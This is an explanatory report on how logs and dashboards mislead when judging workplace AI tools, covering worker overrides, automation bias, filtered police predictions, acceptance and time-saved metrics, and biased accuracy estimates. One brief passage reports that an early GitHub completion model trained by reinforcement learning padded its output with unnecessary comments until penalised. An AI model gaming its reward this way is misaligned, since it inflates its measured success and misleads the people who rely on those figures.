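where λ is the score lost for each extra percentage point of switching, divided by the score gained for each extra point of accuracy. Workers who came back for a second job then rated other workers' profiles themselves, with pay that depended on picking accurate ones. They added about 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 for each percentage point of switching, which makes λ about 0.36. A worker who expected that penalty would keep any answer held with more than 49 per cent confidence (0.85 − 0.36), although switching would improve accuracy up to 85 per cent.

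The concern was hard to dispel. Telling some workers that the specialist had already heard about their good record did not change how often they switched. When Almog let workers choose a trait for their public feedback, 11.9 per cent of those whose reliance on AI stayed private chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8 per cent of those told that the feedback would also mention their use of AI. Blurred images are very different from insurance claims, but the experiment had a clear standard of performance, and many jobs give workers more room to worry about how they look.

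When workers override correct outputs to avoid appearing reliant on the model, the logged data make the model look worse than it is. The override rate can also jump on the day a manager gains access to a dashboard of individual acceptance rates, even though the model hasn't changed. A usage target may have the opposite effect, because it gives workers a reason to show that they rely on the model.

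### Accepting without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output despite available information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, when a worker acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, when a worker misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In the claims office, investigations reveal many errors of commission, but errors of omission stay hidden among the paid claims.

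Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what makes people accept wrong suggestions. They recruited 2,784 participants through the online research platform Prolific and showed them all the same ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggested figures by hand, and experts had established the right answers beforehand. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of their seven suggested figures were wrong.

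The experiment randomly varied three things. Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if their accuracy was in the top 10 per cent.

Neither the opening suggestions nor the bonus had a clear effect. Requiring participants to enter a correction made them readier to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong, but not noticeably worse at telling the two apart. Accuracy was 68 per cent with this requirement and 66 per cent without it, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. A company that adds a compulsory "reason for override" box to its software may likewise see its acceptance rate rise even though the model has not changed.

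Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall, while the more sceptical ones caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The pattern held after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, though Beck and colleagues couldn't assign attitudes at random as they did the other conditions. The sceptics' higher accuracy also partly reflects the mix of suggestions. Four out of seven were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57 per cent and one who accepted everything 43 per cent. Scepticism would improve accuracy less if the model were nearly always right.

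Participants caught some types of mistake far more often than others. They corrected about 82 per cent of the suggestions with a wrong digit or similar slip and 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of those with errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. They may have accepted some of these because they didn't know the answer, not because they failed to check. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many participants would have made the same mistakes alone. The time participants spent also did little to distinguish wrong suggestions from right ones, averaging 54 seconds for wrong suggestions and 55 for right ones.

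The same ambiguity appears in records from real work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 62,915 scans from an American hospital system after it introduced a tool that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the AI's flags in the first year and 12 per cent by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning them, and the researchers can't tell which. Fear of liability for a missed clot could also have made them more willing to agree.

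Records of how people viewed an output can help show whether they checked it, but they don't settle the question. The hospital's software logged whether a radiologist hovered the mouse over the image behind a flag. Radiologists who did so for about a quarter of flags agreed with the AI most often, in 91 per cent of flagged cases. Those who hovered over 8 per cent and those who hovered over 45 per cent both agreed in 81 per cent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8 per cent group was ignoring the tool and the 45 per cent group was examining its flags closely. If so, the two groups had the same override rate for opposite reasons. A radiologist can also check a scan thoroughly without hovering over the AI's image, so the lack of a hover doesn't prove that the radiologist skipped the check.

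### Deleting predictions before anyone else sees them

In some organisations, one person reads the model's output and another acts on it. The first person can remove a contradiction before it reaches the decision-maker, so the decision log won't contain an override.

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes how this happened in the Dutch police. A system called CAS predicted where and when crimes such as burglary were likely in the coming week. Intelligence officers were supposed to add context to the predictions and pass them to local police managers, who decided where to send patrols. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) gives the full account of the 31 months of fieldwork, which centred on the intelligence department of one city police station.

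At first the officers passed on every prediction in long lists, which managers ignored. Managers wanted something short, so the officers cut an average of 28 predicted time slots and 56 locations to five time slots and two locations. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them, like burglary predictions for places with no burglaries the week before. They also added their own details, such as poor locks or a known suspect nearby.

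Later the officers built their own analysis in Excel from police reports and used CAS mainly to check conclusions they had already reached. One explained that when the system "supports our judgment", they could point managers there. Eventually they gave managers a single slide of advice that cited no source. Managers usually followed the advice, unaware that the officers had largely replaced the predictions with their own analysis. The data scientists who built CAS also believed that their predictions were guiding police work.

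The officers had reasons for their distrust. CAS didn't explain its predictions, and the data scientists couldn't explain them either. When the officers investigated why burglaries so often appeared in the morning, they found that many victims had been out all day and could report only a period, such as 8 am to 6 pm. They concluded that the system was using the start of the period as the time of the crime. They proposed another method, but the data scientists insisted on theirs. An officer also reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries in areas where cars weren't allowed, and a data scientist replied that the location was a parking area.

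But some of the officers' rules also deleted predictions where CAS could have contributed something new, such as those for streets with no recent burglaries. Managers hardly need a model to know that burglars may return to last week's street. The fieldwork can't establish whether the deleted predictions were worse than the ones officers kept.

An evaluator who had only the managers' decisions would credit CAS with the officers' judgement. The managers did something similar when burglaries at the station fell by 47 per cent in a year. They attributed the success largely to the algorithm, although the officers were already deleting and rewriting its predictions. *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, a paper on the same police work, reports that police officers increasingly believed algorithmic decisions were objective, even though the recommendations were largely subjective.

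To find such filtering, the evaluator can save every raw output with an identifier and compare it with what reached the decision-maker. Each item in the final advice should match a raw output or carry a note that a person added it. The share of raw outputs that were deleted is useful in itself. The evaluator should then sample the deleted outputs and check whether they came true as often as the ones that were kept, allowing for the effect of any patrols. If they did, the officers were shortening the list without making it more accurate.

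### When overrides are warranted

Selective acceptance can also be a worker's most valuable contribution. De-Arteaga and colleagues had a rare chance to observe this in child welfare because of a technical fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of a child being placed outside the home was high enough, the case was labeled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

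The software wrongly retrieved zeros from the database for some inputs, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. Workers referred for investigation 66 per cent of all cases shown as mandatory, but 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory only because of an incorrect score. They overrode the faulty labels more often, even though each override required approval.

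The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The county then offered services to more than half of the families investigated in the first group and to 15 per cent of those in the second. The service figures cover only cases that workers chose to investigate, but they suggest that workers had noticed real problems that the displayed score did not reflect.

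The workers could hear the call and look up the family's records, including the correct values for the inputs that the software had got wrong. They had also learned the job before the score existed. Newer staff, or staff who see only the score, may do less well. The study counts a score as wrong only if it differs from what the model should have calculated. It doesn't test whether workers spotted scores that were calculated correctly but were still bad predictions.

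Outcomes can mislead an evaluator about overrides too. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that child-welfare models predict whether a child will be placed outside the home, while workers are asked whether the child is at risk. A family with a history of substance abuse may need a visit even if nobody expects the child to be removed. If a worker overrides a low score for that reason and the child stays at home, the recorded outcome makes a justified override look like a mistake. Agreement among workers doesn't establish whether an override was justified, because they may share a false belief. Before counting any override as wrong, the evaluator has to check that the outcome measures what the worker was supposed to decide.

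### A test for warranted selectivity

Selective acceptance is warranted when workers accept right outputs more often than wrong ones because they can tell the difference. To test for this, the evaluator needs a set of cases where they know whether the output was right, what the worker would have decided without it, and whether the worker accepted it.

The claims office's ordinary log can't provide this, because it has outcomes only for referred claims. Among those, every "refer" output counts as an acceptance and every "pay" output as an override, whatever the handlers' reasons. The evaluator needs findings for a sample chosen without regard to the AI's output or the handler's decision. Beck and colleagues had expert answers for every table, and Almog had the true category of every image. Almog also recorded each unaided answer before showing the AI's. Radiologists at the hospital that Lebovitz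 and colleagues observed also made a first judgement before seeing the AI's, but an evaluator can use that judgement only if someone records it.

The unaided judgement is essential because comparing acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs can be badly misleading without it. Suppose there are 500 claims in the same proportions as before, with the handler right about 80 per cent of the time and the model about 70 per cent. The handler's unaided view agrees with 280 right outputs and 30 wrong ones, and disagrees with 70 right outputs and 120 wrong ones. If the handler never reads the outputs and records only their own view, the log will still show acceptance of 280 out of 350 right outputs (80 per cent) and 30 out of 150 wrong ones (20 per cent). The whole difference of 60 percentage points comes from the handler's own skill at the job, even though it looks like an ability to spot the model's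 mistakes.

The evaluator should therefore split the cases by whether the worker's unaided view agreed with the output, then compare acceptance of right and wrong outputs within each group. The invented figures below show how four habits would appear in this comparison.

| How the handler decides | Agreed, output right | Agreed, output wrong | Disagreed, output right | Disagreed, output wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
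| Always keeps own answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Accepts every output | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gives way in half of disagreements, at random | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Looks at the evidence again | 100% | 90% | 60% | 20% |

The most informative figure is usually the difference between the last two columns:

S = P(accept | output right, worker disagreed) − P(accept | output wrong, worker disagreed)

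S is zero for the first three handlers, whose acceptance rates differ widely, and 40 percentage points for the last. A positive S may mean that workers check the evidence or that they know when their own first answer was a guess, and both are good reasons to be selective. When a worker's first answer matched the output, lower acceptance of wrong outputs means that something prompted the worker to reconsider, which is probably rare.

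Almog's averages allow a rough version of the test. When reliance was private, workers and AI disagreed on about 47.7 per cent of images. If the answers they agreed on were all correct, the AI was right on 32.7 per cent of images despite the worker's disagreement, and wrong on 15 per cent. Workers switched on 30.5 per cent of images and gained 23.8 percentage points in accuracy. At least 23.8 of those 30.5 points must then have been switches to a right answer, and at most 6.7 switches to a wrong one. Workers therefore accepted at least 73 per cent (23.8 ÷ 32.7) of the right recommendations that contradicted them and at most 45 per cent (6.7 ÷ 15) of the wrong ones. With reliance visible, the same calculation gives at least 64 per cent and at most 39 per cent. Workers showed some real selectivity in both groups. (A few shared mistakes would narrow the gap somewhat.)

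S alone isn't enough to identify a worker's motive. A worker who distrusts every contradiction and one who fears looking dependent may both reject most outputs they disagree with. Comparing the last two columns before and after a change in who can see the acceptance figures would help tell them apart, because only the second worker has a reason to react. If the 30 per cent rejection rate in the embolism study fell because radiologists were learning, they should have accepted more true flags while continuing to reject false ones. If it fell because they had stopped checking, they would have accepted more of both.

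The evaluator can look for selective adherence by repeating the test for each group of customers, using the same type of output, such as "refer". This takes a large sample. In the example, S is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14, based on the 70 right and 120 wrong outputs that the handler disagreed with. Splitting these outputs equally between two districts widens the margin to about 19 for each district and about 27 for the difference between them. An office with 500 checked claims could detect handlers who follow the model in one district and ignore it in the other, but it would miss a milder bias.

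## Judging usage, acceptance and time-saved figures

To test whether workers are right to accept some outputs and reject others, an evaluator needs known outcomes and a record of each worker's first judgement. The dashboards that managers see contain neither. GitHub's dashboard, for example, shows daily active users, chat requests per active user and the share of code suggestions that users accept. Other companies report how much of the model's output users keep, or how much time it saves. All these figures can change when workers change their habits or the company changes what it shows them, even if the quality of the model's outputs stays the same.

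### Queries and repeated attempts

Query counts are the easiest to inflate. At the Chinese medical-device company described earlier, 31 per cent of queries made under a usage target were repeated or off-task. A claims handler who decides a case without the model and then runs it for the record also adds to the count. Counting each case once, and only if someone used the output, removes most of this inflation.

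Repeated attempts can also make a model look more successful than it is. Suppose a handler asks a model to draft letters to customers, and each draft has a 60 per cent chance of being usable. The handler tries up to three times and keeps the first usable draft. All three attempts fail with probability 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, so if the software stores only the last version, an evaluator will see a success rate of 93.6 per cent rather than 60 per cent.

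For 1,000 letters, the handler needs 1,560 drafts to get 936 usable ones, and 936 ÷ 1,560 is 60 per cent again. The higher figure fairly describes what the handler and the model achieve together in up to three tries, but it is misleading as a measure of the model because it also depends on the handler's patience. With the same model, a handler who gave up after two drafts would reach only 84 per cent.

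This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the handler recognises a usable draft. In practice, a model that fails on a letter once will often fail on it again. Suppose each draft has a 90 per cent chance of being usable for the easy half of letters and a 30 per cent chance for the hard half. First drafts still succeed 60 per cent of the time, but three tries now produce a usable letter in only 83 per cent of cases. The share of all drafts that is usable drops to 50 per cent, because the hard letters go through more drafts. The success rate of first drafts is therefore the safest figure for comparing models.

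Handlers also make mistakes. If they accept every usable draft and a quarter of the unusable ones, they will accept a draft for 97.3 per cent of letters within three tries, but the accepted draft will be usable for only 83.4 per cent of all letters.

Cursor's figures for June 2026 rank short and long conversations with its cloud agents differently depending on whether merged changes are counted per conversation or per turn. About a third of one-turn conversations led to a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 turns or more. Developers merged 67 per cent of the pull requests from the shortest conversations and 59 per cent of those from the longest. Together, these shares imply that about 22 per cent of one-turn conversations and at least 47 per cent of the longest ones produced a merged change. But if each conversation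 opens at most one pull request, the longest ones produced no more than one merged change for every 20 turns, against roughly one in five for the shortest. Neither comparison isolates the effect of trying again, since users may ask for larger changes in long conversations and abandon hopeless ones early.

### Acceptance rates and hidden suggestions

A company can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, learned to do this because it earns a higher reward by staying silent whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25 per cent. (That threshold comes from a simplified reward. The real one, according to Jackson and colleagues, also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.)

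The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Assuming users did the same amount of work as before, they accepted only about 1 per cent more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the rise in the rate came from there being fewer suggestions.

Fewer suggestions may still be an improvement. Jackson and colleagues wanted fewer because wrong ones disrupt programmers' flow. They add that even a perfect model sometimes can't predict what a user will do next. Their announcement doesn't give the starting acceptance rate, but suppose it was 30 per cent. Out of 1,000 suggestions, users would have accepted 300 and rejected 700. With the new version, users would see 790, accept 303 and reject 487. They would lose no useful suggestions overall and have 213 fewer interruptions, which the acceptance rate alone can't show.

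Hiding suggestions can also deprive users of some they would have accepted. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) uses two weeks of logs from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft to train a separate model that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if Copilot had hidden the least promising 52.9 per cent. Programmers had accepted 8.7 per cent of those. Out of every 100 suggestions, they had accepted 22.5, and the filter would have hidden 4.6 of these. That leaves 17.9 acceptances among 47.1 suggestions, or 38 per cent. (The paper gives 45.6 per cent because its formula treats the 4.6 as a percentage of accepted suggestions instead of all suggestions.) With no change to the code model, the acceptance rate would rise by about two-thirds, but programmers would lose a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted.

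Shorter suggestions have a similar effect, because the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution. In another test for *When to Show a Suggestion?*, the researchers cut off correct solutions to 164 programming problems at every possible point, then used a model trained on past acceptances to pick the version of each that programmers would be most likely to accept. When the prompt already contained some of the code, the model picked a version from the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it picked a single token. The researchers warn that their training data came only from Copilot, which may favour short suggestions.

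One alternative is to count accepted characters for every opportunity the tool had to suggest something, as Devin's *The Golden Metrics* proposes. A tool can't raise this figure by withholding suggestions. Devin, which sells a coding tool, argues that a company can't improve the figure much by cutting corners. GitHub's experience gives some reason to doubt this. An early version of its completion model, trained by reinforcement learning, produced overlong completions with too many comments, and GitHub had to penalise unnecessary comments. If users accept such comments because deleting them is a nuisance, the character count will rise.

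The acceptance rate also depends on who is using the tool. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* compares accepted and rejected suggestions in about 66,000 records from 113 developers. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects with high past acceptance rates. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code made no significant difference. A study by Cursor found that junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab and senior developers more likely to accept code from agents. Hiring alone can therefore change the rate. If newcomers accept 40 per cent of suggestions and experienced staff accept 20 per cent, the overall rate rises from 30 to 34 per cent when the share of suggestions shown to newcomers rises from 50 to 70 per cent.

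The same person's willingness to accept suggestions also varies from moment to moment. In earlier work that *When to Show a Suggestion?* draws on, 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared. A model that used these labels predicted acceptance correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent without them. Knowing what they had decided may have influenced the programmers' labels and exaggerated the gap. Still, the result suggests that a busy week or a different kind of task could change the acceptance rate even if the suggestions stayed the same. Comparing the same people on similar work over time reduces these effects.

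### Edits that persist

One weakness of the acceptance rate is that it gives full credit for code that a programmer accepts and then deletes. Counting the code that remains after a few days or weeks avoids this. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe Cursor's "Keep Rate", the fraction of its coding agent's proposed changes that are still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. They treat a low rate as a sign that users had to fix the agent's work.

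Faulty work also survives if nobody checks it. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that, in Cursor data, the figure for AI changes going into the code without a manual check rose from 10 per cent to around 40 per cent in a month. The article describes this figure both as a share of changes and as a share of developers. Suppose one change in ten contains a fault, and reviewers remove every faulty change they read. If they read 90 per cent of changes, 91 per cent of the agent's work survives. If they read 60 per cent, 94 per cent survives. The survival rate rises even though the share of changes that leave a fault in the code increases from 1 per cent to 4 per cent.

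Persistence can also make a model look worse than it is, because a team may delete good code when a customer cancels the feature. Comparing the agent's code with human-written code of the same age in the same project accounts for this. Somebody has to check a random sample of the surviving work to find out whether it is any good.

Cursor also uses a language model to check the user's next message for signs of satisfaction. Heule and Katz regard moving on to another feature as a strong sign of success, and pasting in an error report as a reliable sign of failure. A worker who gives up on the agent, fixes the problem by hand and then asks for something else would look satisfied.

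### Time saved and work outside the log

Estimates of time saved compare how long a task took with AI to how long it would have taken without it. Logs record only part of the first figure, and the second has to be guessed. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides estimated time without AI by time with AI for seven technical staff at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. A language model read 5,305 transcripts from a coding agent and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. Time with AI was the total length of the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

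This way of counting omits manual work done outside the agent. Suppose the language model estimates that a task would take six hours without AI, and the log contains 12 active windows, or two hours. The ratio is 3. If the engineer also spent an hour checking and rewriting the code in another program, the task took three hours and the true ratio is 2. If the engineer distrusted the output and redid the whole six-hour task by hand, the AI saved no time, but the ratio calculated from the log would still be 3.

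The language model's estimates of time without AI also tended to be too high, exceeding a person's in most of 34 comparisons. The model tended to count a task as successful when the user left without complaining. Because it processed each transcript separately, it also missed cases where someone later undid the work or retried a failed task in a new session. When several staff members estimated their own savings, every estimate was below the corresponding figure from the transcripts. METR therefore treats the ratios as a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff had become.

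Even an accurate ratio covers only the tasks people gave to the AI. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with an agent at a ratio of 4 and four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall ratio is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5. Some of the coding might also not have been worth the time it would have taken without AI. In one small sample, tasks that a staff member wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time.

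The difference between doing tasks faster and getting more valuable work done also appears in surveys. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both. The median reported speedup was 3 times, while the medians for three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The sample was not representative, since only about 2 per cent of people contacted by email responded. Remembered time savings are also less reliable than measured ones. In METR's experiment in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19 per cent longer, and developers overestimated the time saved by an average of 40 percentage points.

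Organisations can also overstate savings by timing only the AI, without the people using it. Wang and colleagues found that agents working alone took 88.3 per cent less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully. That comparison leaves out the checking and debugging that slowed down workers who used AI to automate whole tasks.

Errors that surface weeks later are even easier to leave out of time-saved figures. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models each AI-assisted task as taking time to review, plus time for rework if an error slips through. Suppose a task takes one hour by hand. With AI, it takes 15 minutes to review, but one task in ten later needs five hours of rework. A log that stops at the review shows a 75 per cent saving. Including rework, the average task takes 45 minutes, a saving of 25 per cent.

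Customers may still wait longer than before. If tasks arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour and one team handles them in turn, the average wait before work starts is

W = λq ÷ [2(1 − λm)]

where m is the average human time per task in hours and q is the average of that time squared. Squaring gives great weight to the occasional long repair. With one task arriving every two hours on average, the wait is 30 minutes when the team works by hand (m = 1, q = 1) and about 68 minutes when it uses AI (m = 0.75, q = 2.81). AI has cut the average time per task and more than doubled the wait. The result depends on how busy the team is. As Bartolucci and Vivo point out, a team close to its limit can gain a great deal from even a modest cut in average time. At 0.95 tasks per hour, the same figures give a wait of 9.5 hours by hand and about 4.6 hours with AI. These are results from a model,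 but they are a good reason to record total human time, including rework, and waiting time as well.

### Tasks withheld from an experiment

A randomised experiment avoids guessing how long a task would have taken without AI, but workers can still distort the results by choosing which tasks to include. In August 2025 METR began an experiment with 57 experienced open-source developers. They described each task before starting it, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it. When METR (2026) surveyed them, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

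Some developers in METR's experiment left out tasks where they expected AI to help most, which biased the estimated time saving downwards. In an invented example with 100 equally long tasks, AI saves 5 per cent of the time on 80 of them and 50 per cent on the other 20. If developers submit only the 80, the measured saving is 5 per cent, while the true average is 14 per cent. Other developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably lowered the estimate too. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people choosier.

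The raw results showed a time saving of 18 per cent for developers who had been in the first experiment and 4 per cent for new recruits. Both confidence intervals ran from a substantial saving to a 9 per cent slowdown. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound and calls the data very weak evidence of the size of any speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a saving of about 20 per cent after trying to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, compared with roughly 6 per cent overall. The adjustment uses values chosen to favour high savings, so it is better read as a test of how much selection could matter than as a best estimate.

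In the first experiment, too, some developers chose which tasks to include. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Others told the researchers that their tasks were among the smaller ones in their normal work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) calls the net effect of favouring small, well-defined tasks unclear, because experts may also be unusually quick at such tasks without AI.

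METR is considering several remedies. It could give developers a fixed set of tasks, which would stop them from choosing their own but might make the work less realistic. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect.

### Copies in both training and test data

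Engineers usually hold back part of the feedback data to test a retrained model on cases outside its training data. Repeated queries can undermine this test by putting copies of the same case in both the training and test data. Suppose a handler runs the same claim three times, and the engineers randomly assign 80 per cent of log entries to the training data and the rest to the test data. If one copy lands in the test data, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data is 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent. The model may then get the test case right because it memorised a copy during training.

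The more common such copies are, the more they raise the score. If a model gets 70 per cent of new claims right and all the claims it has already seen, and a fifth of the test claims are copies, it will score 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 76 per cent. Removing exact duplicates helps, but a reworded query about the same claim can still reveal the answer. Grouping entries by claim number and assigning each whole group to either training or testing is safer.

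Whether the same workers may appear in both the training and test sets depends on the model's intended use. *When to Show a Suggestion?* tested its acceptance predictor both ways, using AUC, the chance that the predictor ranks a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one. The AUC was 0.780 when no programmer appeared in both sets, and 0.795 when programmers could appear in both and the predictor knew who they were. The higher score is a fair guide for a tool that will keep serving the same people, while the lower one is more relevant for a tool meant for new users.

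The table gives the usual direction of error for each figure. None of the better measures replaces an estimate of accuracy, which requires outcomes.

| Figure | Practice that distorts it | Direction of error | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | Padding to meet a target, or running a task twice | Too high | Distinct cases in which someone used the output |
| Success per task | Retrying and logging only the last draft | Too high | Success rate of first drafts |
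| Acceptance rate | Showing fewer or shorter suggestions | Too high | Accepted and rejected suggestions per hour of work, with the amount of text kept |
| Edits that persist | Leaving output unchecked | Too high | Error rate in a random sample of kept output |
| Time saved, from logs | Checking, redoing or repairing work outside the tool | Too high | Total human time per finished task, including rework |
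| Time saved, from an experiment | Withholding tasks that workers don't want to do without AI | Too low | Random assignment within a fixed set of tasks |
| Test score | Running the same case several times | Too high | Score with all copies of a case kept on one side |

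## Estimating accuracy from a log with selective acceptance

A log shaped by selective acceptance may have outcomes for only an unrepresentative set of cases, or for none. Evaluators then often treat workers' decisions as the right answers, which can make a model look worse than it is, or check only the outputs that workers accepted, which can make the same model look far better.

### Three accuracy figures for one model

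In the earlier example, the model is right on 70 of 100 claims and the handler on 80, and their errors are independent. The handler accepts an output only when it matches the handler's own decision. Each claim has only two possible answers, so when the model and handler are both wrong, their answers match.

| | Handler right | Handler wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 56, accepted | 14, overridden | 70 |
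| Model wrong | 24, overridden | 6, accepted | 30 |

The model's true accuracy is 70 per cent, and the handler agrees with it on 62 of the 100 claims. An evaluator who takes the handler's decisions as the truth will therefore estimate the model's accuracy at 62 per cent. This estimate is 8 points too low because it counts 14 correct outputs as errors and 6 errors as correct. An evaluator who learns only the outcomes of accepted outputs will find that 56 of 62 were right and estimate accuracy at 90 per cent.

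Both mistaken figures depend on the handler as well as the model. If m is the model's accuracy and w the worker's, and their errors are independent,

share accepted = mw + (1 − m)(1 − w)

accuracy among accepted outputs = mw ÷ [mw + (1 − m)(1 − w)]

A model that tossed a coin for every claim would have an accuracy of 80 per cent among accepted outputs, because that figure would depend only on the handler's accuracy. Pairing the 70 per cent model with a handler who is right 90 per cent of the time raises agreement to 66 per cent and accuracy among accepted outputs to 95 per cent. Both measures also understate real improvements. If the model's accuracy rose from 70 to 80 per cent, agreement with the original handler would rise by only 6 points and accuracy among accepted outputs by 4.

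An evaluator who knows how accurate the handler is might be tempted to solve the first equation for m:

m = (share accepted + w − 1) ÷ (2w − 1)

With the figures above, this gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.7, which is correct. But the formula assumes that the model's errors are independent of the handler's, and people and models often get the same cases wrong. Suppose forged invoices fool both, so that they share 12 mistakes instead of 6. The model is still right on 70 claims and the handler on 80, but they now agree on 74. Scoring the model against the handler's decisions then overstates its accuracy, and the formula overstates it further, at 90 per cent. The office can't tell from the log alone which situation it is in.

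### When easy or hard cases have outcomes

In most workplaces, the cases with known outcomes overlap only partly with the cases where workers accepted the AI's output. A hospital, for example, learns the results only of the tests its doctors order. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated five patterns of missing outcomes to see how each affects common performance measures.

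Corbin and colleagues generated 10,000 cases for each pattern, each with two recorded facts and a yes-or-no outcome. The model used the exact formula linking the facts to the chance of a "yes", so its probabilities were perfect, but it classified only 75 per cent of cases correctly because the outcomes were partly random. They then hid some of the outcomes and evaluated the model again on the rest.

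The table shows three of the measures. Sensitivity is the share of real "yes" cases that the model classifies as "yes". Positive predictive value is the share of its "yes" outputs that are right. Calibration is good if, for example, when the model gives cases a 30 per cent chance of being "yes", 30 per cent of them turn out to be "yes".

| Outcomes in the data | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Calibration |
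|---|---|---|---|
| All (the truth) | 0.75 | 0.75 | Good |
| A random half | 0.75 | 0.75 | Looks good |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.63 | 0.63 | Looks good |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.85 | 0.85 | Looks good |
| Every "no", half of each "yes" group | 0.75 | 0.61 | Seems to overstate risk |
| Every "yes", half of each "no" group | 0.75 | 0.86 | Seems to understate risk |

A hard case here is one where the model's probability is close to 50 per cent. If handlers refer doubtful claims and pay the obvious ones, the office will have outcomes mainly for hard cases, and a sound model will look mediocre. A lender that approves only clear-cut applicants will see mainly easy cases and overestimate its model. AUC, which measures how well the model ranks cases, was even more sensitive. Its true value was 0.84, but the estimate was 0.68 on hard cases and 0.91 on easy ones.

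An evaluator can get some idea of the direction of the bias by comparing the model's scores for cases with and without recorded outcomes. If the scores for cases with outcomes cluster around 50 per cent and the others lie near 0 or 100, the measured accuracy is probably too low. This check can't detect selection based on information missing from the model's inputs.

### Why selection on the outcome damages calibration

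Choosing easy or hard cases doesn't affect calibration because the choice depends only on the recorded facts. Among cases with the same recorded facts, those with outcomes are still typical of the rest. They are not typical if a "yes" is more likely to be logged than a "no".

Suppose a "yes" reaches the log with probability a and a "no" with probability b. Among logged cases to which a perfectly calibrated model gives probability p, the share of "yes" outcomes will be

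ap ÷ [ap + b(1 − p)]

If half the "yes" outcomes are missing (a = 0.5, b = 1), a forecast of 50 per cent appears to come true only a third of the time. Losing a random half of the "yes" cases doesn't change sensitivity, which is the share of those cases that the model correctly identified. Positive predictive value does change, because it depends on the balance between "yes" and "no" cases.

The claims office's own log has this problem, since an investigator examines a claim only if the handler refers it. Suppose that half of the 100 claims are bad, and that the model is right on 70 per cent of both good and bad claims and the handler on 80 per cent. The handler refers 40 bad claims and 10 good ones. For these 50, the model's outputs were:

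| Investigator's finding | Model output "refer" | Model output "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claim | 28 | 12 |
| Good claim | 3 | 7 |

In the log, the model's "refer" outputs appear to be right 90 per cent of the time (28 of 31) and its "pay" outputs 37 per cent (7 of 19). Across all 100 claims, each type of output is right 70 per cent of the time. The gap comes entirely from the handler's skill at picking out bad claims, but a manager reading the log might well tell staff to trust every "refer" and ignore every "pay".

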